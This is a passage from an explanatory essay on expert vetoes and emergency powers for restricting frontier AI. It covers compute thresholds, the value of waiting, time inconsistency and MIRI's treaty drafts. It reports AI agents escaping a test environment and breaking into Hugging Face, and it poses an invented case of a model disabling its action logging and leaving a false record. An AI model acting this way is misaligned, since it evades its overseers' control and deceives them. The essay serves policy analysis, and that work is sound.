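# Expert veto and emergency powers in the governance of transformative AI

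## What would an expert veto and an emergency power do?

An expert veto prevents anyone from weakening a restriction on very capable AI systems without the consent of a body of technical experts. An emergency power lets a named authority impose a restriction or order a halt without waiting for the ordinary procedure to finish. Together, they make restrictions quick to tighten and hard to loosen, though a law could include only one of them.

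Such plans usually concern transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society would rival that of the industrial revolution. The definition covers any such system, however it works. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, similarly puts AI among the few technologies that reshape every area of policy.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models of its day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A California law, SB 53, already requires these companies to publish their safety frameworks, report major incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, StateScoop reported. These are duties to disclose, and the company still decides whether to train or release a model. A veto or an emergency order would apply to that decision.

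A restriction also needs a measurable threshold. One common choice is a compute threshold, a limit on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, above which rules apply. It is attractive because a regulator can count operations before the model exists. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would instead generally cover systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing at prevailing cloud prices, according to Anadolu Agency. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so the rule loosens without a vote. OpenAI prefers perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, in combination with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according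 to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). "Easing" therefore has to cover more than raising a number, because a minister who cannot change the number may still be able to rewrite the definition behind it or grant an exemption.

The danger that most often motivates these plans is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' authority and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. OpenAI's leaders warn that even a system designed to follow human intentions could become hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) instead stresses the developer's conduct, including whether a system's developer is "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".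 An expert veto or an emergency power could impose that requirement.

The question became practical in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. After the breach, AI company staff published a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic later delayed training its next one by at least six weeks. Meanwhile, members of Congress and the governor of California proposed powers to order a shutdown.

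### Who must agree, and who may act first

An expert veto settles who must agree before anyone loosens a rule. An emergency power settles who may act before everyone has agreed.

A plan to limit AI can easily leave both the expert veto and the emergency power unsettled. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing a limit, and the limits could change as safeguards improved. This gives a procedure for easing the limits, but InfoCom notes that the company left open how anyone would enforce them and what part governments might play. A developer that believes its safeguards are good enough therefore has no specific body to convince. An expert veto would fill that gap with a technical body, meaning the expert staff or committee that administers the restrictions, as distinct from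 the governments or directors above it.

The table sets out the usual design. In it, a trigger is the finding or event that the authority must establish before it may use an emergency power, and a sunset is the date on which a measure lapses unless someone renews it.

| Change | Who decides | How fast | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easing, under an expert veto | The political authority, with the technical body's consent | As slowly as the experts' review requires | The restriction stays |
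| Tightening, by the ordinary procedure | The political authority, usually after consultation | Months or years | The rules stay as they are |
| Tightening, under an emergency power | One named authority, once it has established the trigger | Hours or days | No order issues; an order already made stands until its sunset or until someone lifts it |

California's proposal fits the bottom row. An order would be binding immediately, while a court reviewed it, and officials would withdraw it when the imminent danger had passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

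The default rule, in the last column, greatly affects how much power a technical body has. Under the top row, a body that cannot reach a decision has refused the request. If the statute instead approved any request the experts did not answer within sixty days, the same body would have much less power, and a developer could gain by overwhelming it with paperwork. A default can also restrict developers from the start. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* describes a bill proposed by Senator Sanders that would make companies suspend work on advanced AI until regulators had established safety requirements. Without such a clause, companies could keep working however long the regulator took. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, here meaning AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions or could threaten humanity. Neither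 experts nor ministers could ease that ban, because only a new act of Congress could undo it.

Governments can also hold a veto, and discussions of "veto" often fail to distinguish this from an expert veto. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would let the US government stop a model's release. Officials would hold that power over companies, and experts might only advise them. In another arrangement, governments hold a veto over the experts, so ministers can refuse to raise a limit even when the technical body concludes that raising it is safe. A law can include both an expert veto and a government veto, in which case easing a limit requires consent from both sides.

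### From advice to an absolute veto

Expert influence comes in at least four strengths. They differ in the consequences a minister faces for going ahead after the experts have said no.

Decision-makers who reject expert advice risk embarrassment at most, and may not risk even that if the advice is confidential. California's recommendations came from an advisory arrangement. Four outside experts advised on the report, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the former White House science official Alondra Nelson, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The legislature may adopt or drop their recommendations.

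A duty to give reasons leaves the decision with the minister but requires a published explanation for departing from the advice. This is a useful check because a minister who rejects the technical body's finding that monitoring is inadequate, for example, must give a reason that legislators or a court can later compare with what happened. It does very little to restrain a minister who doesn't mind looking wrong.

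A delaying veto lets the experts hold up an easing of restrictions for a fixed period, after which the political authority may proceed regardless. Amodei has proposed something close to this for one particular use of AI. After a developer builds a markedly more capable model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. The initial wait would apply to every such model, so the agency would exercise judgement only in deciding on an extension. The strength of that power depends on whether the law caps the extension, because an agency that could renew the wait indefinitely would in effect have an absolute veto.

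Under an absolute veto, the restriction stands for as long as the experts withhold consent, although a legislature that created the veto can normally repeal it. Some designs include an override, which lets elected or political authorities set aside the experts' decision without changing the law. The easier the override is to use, the closer the veto comes to being only advice. A government that controls parliament could easily win a simple majority vote to override the experts, but it might struggle to win a two-thirds vote.

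These four strengths also apply to emergency powers, where the experts' role is usually to say whether the trigger has occurred. If a law let an official order a halt only after a panel had confirmed the danger, the panel would have a veto over tightening restrictions. That is the reverse of an expert veto as defined here, and it could prevent the quick action that the emergency power is meant to allow.

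### Training, internal use, release and operation

Either power may apply at several points in a model's life, and a law that reaches one of them may miss the rest.

A power over training can prevent a dangerous system from being built, but whoever exercises it has to reason from smaller or older models because the new one doesn't exist yet. Internal use begins when the developer's own staff start using the finished model, often to write code or run experiments. Evaluators can then examine the model itself, though the public may not know it exists. Release makes the model available to customers, or to everyone if the developer publishes the weights, the numerical values that make up the trained model. Continued operation is the period after release, when a halt also harms people who rely on the model. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio said in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*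 that workflows could stop overnight if a model suddenly became unavailable.

Internal use is the stage legislators could most easily overlook, since product regulation tends to start at the point of sale. This stage also includes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing their successors. One of the two models in the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release, so a veto over release alone would not have covered it.

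Recent proposals would apply before a model is released. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Amodei's outline for legislation would require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally, and would let the government block models that independent testing found unsafe. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the California plan would let the state cap the computing power a company uses to have AI systems do AI research. Shutdown powers are less clearly defined, and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it "dangerously unclear" what a kill switch would shut off.

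### An invented case

Suppose a country forbids training runs above 10<sup>27</sup> operations. A developer asks the government to raise the limit to 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> so that it can train a successor to its current model. The technical body finds that the developer's monitoring tools miss too much of what the current model does, and objects. The minister in charge wants to grant the request anyway. A month after the minister's decision, an evaluator (an outside organisation that tests AI models) reports that, in testing, the current model switched off the software that logs its actions and left a false record in its place. The developer's staff use this model every day to write code.

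If the technical body can only advise, the minister has raised the limit and the new run has been going for a month. If the minister must also give reasons, the same is true, but the minister has published a statement that the monitoring was good enough and now has to defend it. Under a 90-day delaying veto, the run has not begun, and 60 days remain to examine the logging failure and reconsider. Under an absolute veto, the limit stays where it was until the experts are satisfied.

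The delay looks wise here because the evaluator's report arrived before it ended. If the evaluator had needed four months, training would have started after 90 days, about a month before the report. If the "false record" had turned out to be a bug in the logging software, the developer would have lost time for nothing. An expert veto guards against easing restrictions too quickly, but it offers no remedy when the experts are too cautious.

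No version of the veto would affect the current model, because the developer trained it lawfully under the old limit and nobody is asking to ease any rule that applies to it. Only an emergency power could restrict it. The authority would first have to decide whether one unreplicated report is enough to trigger the power, and then how much to stop. It might suspend only the model's use inside the company, or it might also halt the new training run, if there is one.

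An order to halt would take effect on the new run at once, whereas restoring the old limit would not. Suppose the developer's computers perform 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. The whole run then takes about 116 days, and after 30 days it has used roughly 7.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is below the original limit of 10<sup>27</sup>. Even if the minister restored that limit the same afternoon, the developer could lawfully continue until day 39.

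Suppose the order expires after 30 days. Two weeks in, the developer repairs its logging and the technical body is satisfied. The technical body still cannot lift the order, because an expert veto lets it block the easing of restrictions but not require it. The opposite disagreement, in which the authority wants to lift the order and the experts object, is harder to resolve because the law must specify whether ending an emergency measure counts as easing. If it does, the authority may hesitate to issue an order it cannot revoke alone. Otherwise, the model returns to use on day 31 even though nobody has found it safe.

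## Why make AI restrictions easier to tighten than to loosen?

The main argument for easing AI restrictions slowly and tightening them quickly is that a government may be unable to undo the results of easing one by mistake, but it can still lift one it has kept too long. A second argument is that governments may face strong pressure to drop a rule they had good reason to adopt.

### Waiting pays only if someone learns something

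Economists first worked out the argument about irreversible mistakes for wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wilderness when nobody yet knows what it will be worth. Development can't be undone, so preserving the land has extra value because society can learn more before deciding whether to develop it. The economist Claude Henry published a parallel argument the same year. The extra value from waiting is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the decision-maker is uncertain, the action is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more.

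An example with invented numbers shows how much the value of waiting depends on what is learned in the meantime. Suppose that easing a restriction brings a benefit of 1 a year for the next ten years if it is safe and a loss of 50 if it is unsafe, with a 10% chance that it is unsafe. Waiting uses up one of the ten years.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Ease now | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 | 4 |
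| Wait a year, learn the truth, ease only if safe | 0.9 × 9 | 8.1 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, ease anyway | 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 50 | 3.1 |

Waiting a year forfeits an expected benefit of 0.9. Knowing whether the system is safe is worth 5, because it removes a one-in-ten chance of losing 50. Even a weak test can therefore justify the wait. A test that never raised a false alarm would break even if it caught an unsafe system 18% of the time.

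Easing at once becomes the better choice if answers come too slowly or harm is too unlikely. If the truth took six years to emerge, waiting for it would be worth 3.6, less than easing at once. If the chance of harm were 1%, easing at once would be worth 9.4, and waiting a year would be worth only 8.9, even if it revealed the truth with certainty. A restriction that is never lifted is worth 0. A technical body that can refuse requests but has no budget for testing will therefore tend to produce the outcome in the bottom row of the table, or a worse one.

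The argument is also difficult to apply to AI because some information comes only from training new models. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Some knowledge about AI does arrive that way, since researchers can study existing models and improve their tests while a limit stays in place. But Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, acknowledge that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before a developer trains it. They take this as a reason for conservative limits, but it also means that some questions about larger models will stay open for as long as the limit forbids training them. A technical body could address this by consenting to one supervised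 training run before it consents to a higher limit for everyone, though that run would carry some of the risk it was meant to measure.

### Which mistakes are hard to undo

The argument also holds only if the mistake is irreversible. If the government in the example could spot an unsafe system quickly and withdraw it after a loss of only 1, easing restrictions now would be worth 8.9, more than waiting a year for certainty.

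*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) rates how easily governments could reverse different ways of losing control of AI development. The ratings are the judgements of Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that favours an international halt. He considers it almost impossible to reverse the training of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of its weights or the discovery of a more efficient training method. He rates the spread of untracked AI chips as difficult to reverse and the evasion of chip monitoring as reversible.

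His argument is most persuasive on the subject of models. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, and training leaves many copies on different machines. Even if a developer deleted them all, it could not prove this to a suspicious foreign government. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards, so inspectors would have to watch a great many small data centres instead of a handful of large ones.

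A hosted model, which runs only on its developer's servers, is easier to withdraw than one whose weights have been published. An expert veto is therefore easier to justify for training limits and the publication of weights than for rules about which customers may use a hosted model.

### Governments that are expected to give way

A government that sets the right limit may still fail to keep it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains one reason with the example of a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. Once houses are there, the government's best course is to build dams and levees to protect them. People foresee this, so they build. If they knew that no levees would come, they would stay away, and none would be needed. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the plan that is best in advance is no longer the best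 choice when the time comes to carry it out.

A training limit could fail in the same way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the government would most like companies not to build data centres for training runs above the limit, and values that outcome at 0. If a company builds one anyway and the government keeps the limit, the investment sits idle and jobs are lost, which the government values at −2. If the government raises the limit, it accepts some danger but saves the investment, for −1. A government that is free to choose will raise the limit. The company knows this and builds, so the government ends up with −1. If raising the limit required the consent of experts who had no stake in the investment, the company would not build, and the government would get 0. Barnett observes that companies are already building data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving.

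In Kydland and Prescott's two-period model, people's first decision, *x*<sub>1</sub>, depends partly on the policy they expect in the second period, π<sub>2</sub>. A government that chooses π<sub>2</sub> only after *x*<sub>1</sub> is settled ignores that influence. Its choice is the best available only if π<sub>2</sub> has no effect on *x*<sub>1</sub>, or if *x*<sub>1</sub> makes no difference to society. This problem arises even though the government in the model takes the whole future into account, and it doesn't require a greedy ruler or conflicting interests. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that it arises even in a society of identical households.

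Competitive pressure may lead a government to relax a limit. If a foreign laboratory pulls ahead, the government may come to fear losing more than it fears an accident. A binding rule would usefully restrain a government that was panicking, but it would also obstruct a sensible response to the news.

Kydland and Prescott argued for fixed rules. An expert veto keeps discretion but moves it from ministers to experts, so it helps only if experts feel the pressure less. Countries make a similar bet when they let central banks set interest rates.

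The experts also have to promise credibly that they will ease the limit when developers meet the conditions for doing so. Kydland and Prescott's other example is patents. Once an invention exists, society gains most by letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would invent less. Similarly, a developer that has spent heavily on safeguards might find that the technical body still refuses to ease the limit, because the safeguards already exist and the body loses nothing by refusing. A developer that expects this has less reason to build them. The technical body can reduce the problem by publishing its conditions for consent in advance.

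### What an additional veto does

The political scientist George Tsebelis's veto-player theory offers a way to work out how firmly a veto would hold a limit in place. A veto player is any person or body that must agree to a change. A change passes only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo, so adding a veto player can rule out some changes but cannot make new ones possible.

Suppose the training limit is 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the minister would like 10<sup>27</sup>, and each party accepts any limit closer to its ideal than the present one, with distance measured in factors of ten. The minister alone would accept anything up to 10<sup>29</sup>. If a technical body whose ideal is about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> also has a veto, it will accept nothing above 10<sup>26</sup>, so the limit can rise tenfold at most. Adding a veto for a foreign government that likes the present limit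 would block any rise. But if that government's ideal were 10<sup>26</sup>, its veto would change nothing, because it would accept every increase the technical body accepts. How far the limit can rise therefore depends less on the number of vetoes than on how far apart their holders' views are.

If all three parties also had to agree to lower the limit, correcting a limit that proved too high would be as hard as raising one. A law that adds vetoes in both directions therefore protects whatever limit is in force, including a bad one. An expert veto avoids this by applying only to loosening, and it leaves tightening to as few people as possible.

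### What slow easing costs

The most obvious drawback is that people forgo benefits while a restriction stands. Scher and colleagues, whose proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, accept that it would sacrifice useful capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They would keep existing models in use and allow exemptions for activities such as self-driving cars and medical technology. This would preserve many benefits, but not those that a more capable general model might have provided.

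In the worked example, waiting a year for certainty stops being worthwhile once the benefit of easing exceeds about 5.6 a year. Scher and colleagues would answer that the loss is much greater than 50, since they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. Most of the disagreement about delay is about the size and probability of that loss. Some of the benefits lost by waiting can't be recovered either. Critics of slow drug approval often point out that some patients die before a treatment arrives. In such cases, the option-value argument supports easing as well as waiting.

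Under an expert veto, a restriction stays in place even if the technical body is only undecided, so it can also outlast the reason for it. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting their proposed halt, including a field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with years of success behind it and an established consensus that its methods work. These conditions give developers something to aim at, but there is no agreed way to measure consensus, and a cautious body could always ask for more of it. Scher and colleagues expect that the halt might last for decades, and in the worked example even six years was too long.

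Rivals who are not bound by the restriction can make waiting pointless. Suppose the government in the example waits a year and learns the truth, but a rival country eases its rules in the meantime. If an unsafe system would do the same damage everywhere, waiting is worth 3.1, the same as if the government had learned nothing. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They and Barnett conclude that lasting restraint needs an international agreement that each side can verify.

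Without such an agreement, a country could still delay for less time than its lead without falling behind. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, for example, would fit within a six-month lead, if that rough 2025 estimate still holds, but an absolute veto lasting several years would not. A country that gave its experts such a veto would also need a way to respond if a rival were caught cheating. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a secret foreign project against the danger of abandoning the agreement. An override would leave that choice to elected governments, though it would also let them yield to ordinary competitive pressure.

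### A fixed compute threshold loosens by itself

A compute threshold becomes less strict over time, even if the law doesn't change, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same number of operations. The argument so far has assumed that restrictions stay equally strict. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as the company's much older GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A compute threshold that allowed GPT-3 would also have allowed gpt-oss-20b.

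If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, it falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln *r* years. At a threefold annual fall, a capability that needed 10<sup>25</sup> operations would need 10<sup>24</sup> after about 2.1 years. At a sixfold fall, this would take about 1.3 years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that, at roughly threefold a year, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. It also estimates that the price of computing falls about 1.3-fold a year. A threshold in dollars, like the $100 million in the AI Kill Switch Act, would loosen through both effects, by about 3.9-fold a year.

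The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI and others. The paper covers models up to 2023 and leaves out the further training that developers do after the main run. Most later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. It then measured how much capability rises with compute within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, where the training method stays the same, and attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods and data. Its central estimate is sixfold a year, but this depends heavily on which Llama generation is used. Llama 2 implies fourfold and Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold.

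MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead tracks which model reached each capability level with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025. It estimates 16-fold to 60-fold progress a year, depending on how one averages the levels, and forecasts about 20-fold over the following year. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds 1.6-fold when data and model size are fixed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives about 3.5-fold from the length of tasks models can complete.

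| Source | Annual fall in compute needed | Range given | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | – | 4.9 years |
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 2.1 years |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | – | 1.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 1 year |
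| MIRI | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 9 months |

Epoch AI's tenfold figure is Ho's best guess from February 2026, and he warns that it might change from day to day. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and tests become too easy within a year or two, so each estimate is based on few models. The estimates also measure different things. Gundlach's excludes gains from better data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the improvement.

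The drift might also slow under a binding limit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from growth in compute. In its experiments, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If developers could no longer scale up, they would lose that source of improvement, and the limit would loosen more slowly than the historical rates suggest. But these experiments used at most 10<sup>18</sup> operations, a tiny fraction of what training a frontier model takes. Developers could also keep improving their data, or train small models on the output of larger ones that already exist. DistilBERT, an early model trained this way, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute.

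An expert veto does nothing to slow this drift, because developers don't need consent to improve their training methods. Scher and colleagues would slow it by restricting research into more efficient methods, which they call "controversial and normally a bad idea". They also set their threshold slightly below the compute used for leading models in August 2025. One of those models, DeepSeek-V3, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, developers could match DeepSeek-V3 within the limit after one year.

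A legislature could instead schedule the limit to fall, perhaps to a third of its value each year, unless the technical body agreed to hold it steady. If nobody acted, the limit would stay about as strict as before, provided the schedule matched the true rate. If the true rate were sixfold, the limit would still loosen twofold a year. If it were 1.6-fold, the limit would become nearly twice as strict every year without anyone deciding that it should.

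A schedule cannot account for sudden improvements either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2. After another discovery of that size, an authority limited to the ordinary procedure might spend months or years enforcing a threshold that was effectively about seven times looser than legislators intended. With a fast power to tighten, the authority could lower the threshold as soon as it learned of the discovery, and the expert veto would then prevent ministers from raising it again without the experts' agreement. The authority would still have to learn of the discovery, and the developer would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

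## Who would hold these powers under the proposed international agreements?

Governments would hold most of these powers. The most detailed drafts let a technical official tighten limits immediately, but none of the plans described here gives experts a binding veto over easing them. In the most detailed draft, the United States and China can each use a veto to overrule the experts.

### Two governments above the experts

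Scher and colleagues at MIRI published that draft in November 2025, as fifteen articles with a commentary on each. The countries that joined would form a coalition with two governing bodies. The Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would set policy and the budget. The Coalition Technical Body would administer the restrictions, which include bans on training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and on giving an existing model more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations of further training, as well as compulsory monitoring of any run above 10<sup>22</sup>.

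Under Article III the Council acts only by consensus, so either member can block a proposal. Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions. For example, if the technical body concluded after years of tests that the limit could safely rise to 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, China alone could veto the increase. It could also veto a decision to lower the limit.

Nothing in the fifteen articles gives the technical body a matching power over the Council. Article XIV lets the Council amend the agreement, including its limits, by consensus. If Washington and Beijing agreed on 10<sup>26</sup>, the limit would rise even if every scientist on the staff objected. The Council would first have to explain its reasons and the effects it expected to the other member countries. The Director-General, who heads the technical body, could publish alarming test results, because Article XIII permits disclosure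 that may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. The experts' power over easing the limits therefore falls somewhere between giving advice and being owed reasons for the decision, since the Council owes its reasons to other governments.

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the halt, which also include strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. These conditions appear only in their discussion of the agreement. The articles don't make easing the halt depend on them, so the Council could lift it even if none were met.

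Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. This works if only one government feels the pressure. If a recession made both governments want the growth that larger models might bring, the second veto would not protect the limits, but a veto held by experts with different priorities might. The experts seem to have no veto for practical reasons. Scher and colleagues want decision-making power to reflect geopolitical realities, because no agreement would work without both countries, and they expect the coalition to respond faster if fewer parties have to approve a change. The Council could later admit other powers, but each would also have a veto.

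The draft is unclear about what happens if the technical body proposes an ordinary change and neither government responds. Article XIV allows the technical body to change definitions and methods subject to the Council's veto, and MIRI's *Summary* describes the body as updating the thresholds as needed. On that reading, the change would take effect, whether it was looser or stricter. But the commentary on the same article treats any relaxation of the thresholds as needing consensus, so a looser limit would not take effect without a response. A final text could have stricter limits take effect unless a government vetoed them, and looser limits only after both governments had agreed.

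### What the technical body could stop

The technical body has more power over particular activities than over the limits themselves. If monitoring of a training run reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, Article IV lets the technical body pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until it judges that training can safely continue. The order has no expiry date. If a country discovers a run above the limit, it must stop the run, and only the technical body can approve its resumption. The technical body has similar powers over hardware. If it finds that it cannot tell what a cluster of AI chips is doing, the owner must switch the chips off. A chip factory that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips until the technical body declares the monitoring acceptable.

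In each of these cases, activity resumes only when experts are satisfied, which is close to an expert veto on a small scale. But the governments' veto covers the technical body's decisions without any stated exception, so read literally it also covers pause orders. A government could cancel an order to pause a worrying model that its own company was training, or veto a finding that a rival's run was safe to resume. The drafters could prevent both by exempting pause orders from the veto.

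The technical body also keeps a list of permitted techniques. A run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations may use only methods on the list, so developers could not lawfully use a newly discovered training method in such a run, however efficient it was, until the experts added it. This would partly counter the drift of compute thresholds. Taking a dangerous method off the list may be slower than changing a threshold. The Director-General's emergency power covers compute thresholds, the size of chip cluster that requires monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research, but the clause does not mention the list.

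The technical body may authorise exemptions for activities that the Director-General considers safe, even for runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, but either government can veto them. The governments cannot use this procedure to grant an exemption that the experts oppose, though they could amend the agreement instead.

The separation between experts and governments is less clear for research. One division of the technical body decides which AI research to prohibit and which to monitor, and every member country sends a representative to it. A dispute between governments could therefore reappear inside the technical body.

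Before any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations can begin, American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both approve it in writing. Because this rule applies throughout the coalition, either the United States or China could block a large training run in France or Japan, even if the technical body considered it harmless.

### Thirty days under the emergency clause

The Director-General may change a compute threshold immediately if inaction poses a security risk. The change expires after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either Council member can block approval.

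Suppose that on day 0 the Director-General learns of a method that makes smaller training runs dangerous, and lowers the limit from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> operations. A developer with 1,000 H100 chips had planned a run of 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> and must wait. On day 30 the United States wants to keep the lower limit but China objects, so the limit returns to 10<sup>24</sup>, even though the Director-General and the United States still think it is too high. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s could perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations in 7.3 days. At the same rate per chip, the developer could complete its run in about six days.

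American inspectors could still stop it by refusing approval. If they refused every request above 10<sup>23</sup>, the United States could in effect keep the lower limit for new runs as long as it liked. But inspectors give approval before training starts, so if they had approved this run before day 0 and the emergency change had only interrupted it, they would not get another chance to refuse. The technical body could then try to pause the run, but it would need evidence of worrying capabilities, and China could veto the order.

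China might be able to end the emergency limit before day 30. The emergency clause keeps a change in effect for thirty days, which suggests that governments cannot cancel it sooner. But the general veto in Article III has no waiting period, and the commentary describes the technical body's rapid decisions as subject to it. If that veto applies from the start, the limit could end on day 1. The draft also leaves open whether the Director-General could impose the same limit again on day 31, a common problem with powers that expire.

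The emergency clause covers "changes", which include loosening the limit as well as tightening it. A Director-General could therefore raise the limit at once by arguing that the coalition urgently needed a stronger model to defend itself against someone else's model. If the limit rose to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a developer with 10,000 H100s could train a model of that size in about 12 days, again at the same rate per chip. The old limit would return on day 30, but the model would still exist. Both countries' inspectors would have to approve such a run, which makes abuse less likely, but the drafters could remove the danger by confining the clause to changes that tighten restrictions.

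The strongest emergency power in the draft belongs to individual countries. Under Article XII, a member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement may take "Protective Actions", which as a last resort include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes. Members should normally try sanctions and other pressure first, but may skip these in an emergency. The Council reviews each action afterwards. If a finding against an action requires consensus, as the Council's other decisions do, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

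### The earlier draft: fifteen members and a majority vote

An earlier treaty draft accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. Article III of that draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a Council of fifteen. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and the other ten go to elected countries from different regions. No member has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority, but appointing or dismissing the Director-General takes two-thirds.

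The Director-General has the same thirty-day emergency power as in the November draft. The Council first seeks consensus on whether to keep an emergency change. If it reaches none within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. In the example, China's objection would fail by fourteen votes to one and the limit would stay at 10<sup>23</sup>. A country could no longer end an emergency measure merely because its own developer had caused the alarm. But the Council can meet with only ten members present, so six votes could keep the measure in force even if the United States and China both voted against it, and it is doubtful that either country would obey.

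This draft comes closer to an expert veto than the later one does. Under *Article XIV*, the agency's technical staff may change the definitions and methods behind the training limits "with a majority vote from the Executive Council", so a change needs both a staff proposal and the Council's approval. If the staff refused to propose a higher limit, the remaining route would be a formal amendment, which any single member country could defeat. On this reading, the staff could keep a limit in place by declining to act, though the draft never describes this as a veto. Ten of the Council's fifteen members could still get around the staff by dismissing the Director-General and appointing someone more willing.

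*Article IV* also requires two-thirds of the Council to approve an exemption for a particular activity, and the Director-General to judge the activity safe in the form proposed. Oddly, exempting a medical project therefore takes more votes than raising the limit for everyone.

The same article contains a default in developers' favour. If a country reports a planned run of between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations and the agency doesn't respond within thirty days, the run is approved. The agency can prevent this without finishing its review by giving notice that it needs longer. It can do so as many times as it likes, although the country may appeal against excessive delay. The November draft reversed this default, so a run in that range cannot start without written approval from both countries' inspectors.

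### Pauses by safety institutes and bans with conditions

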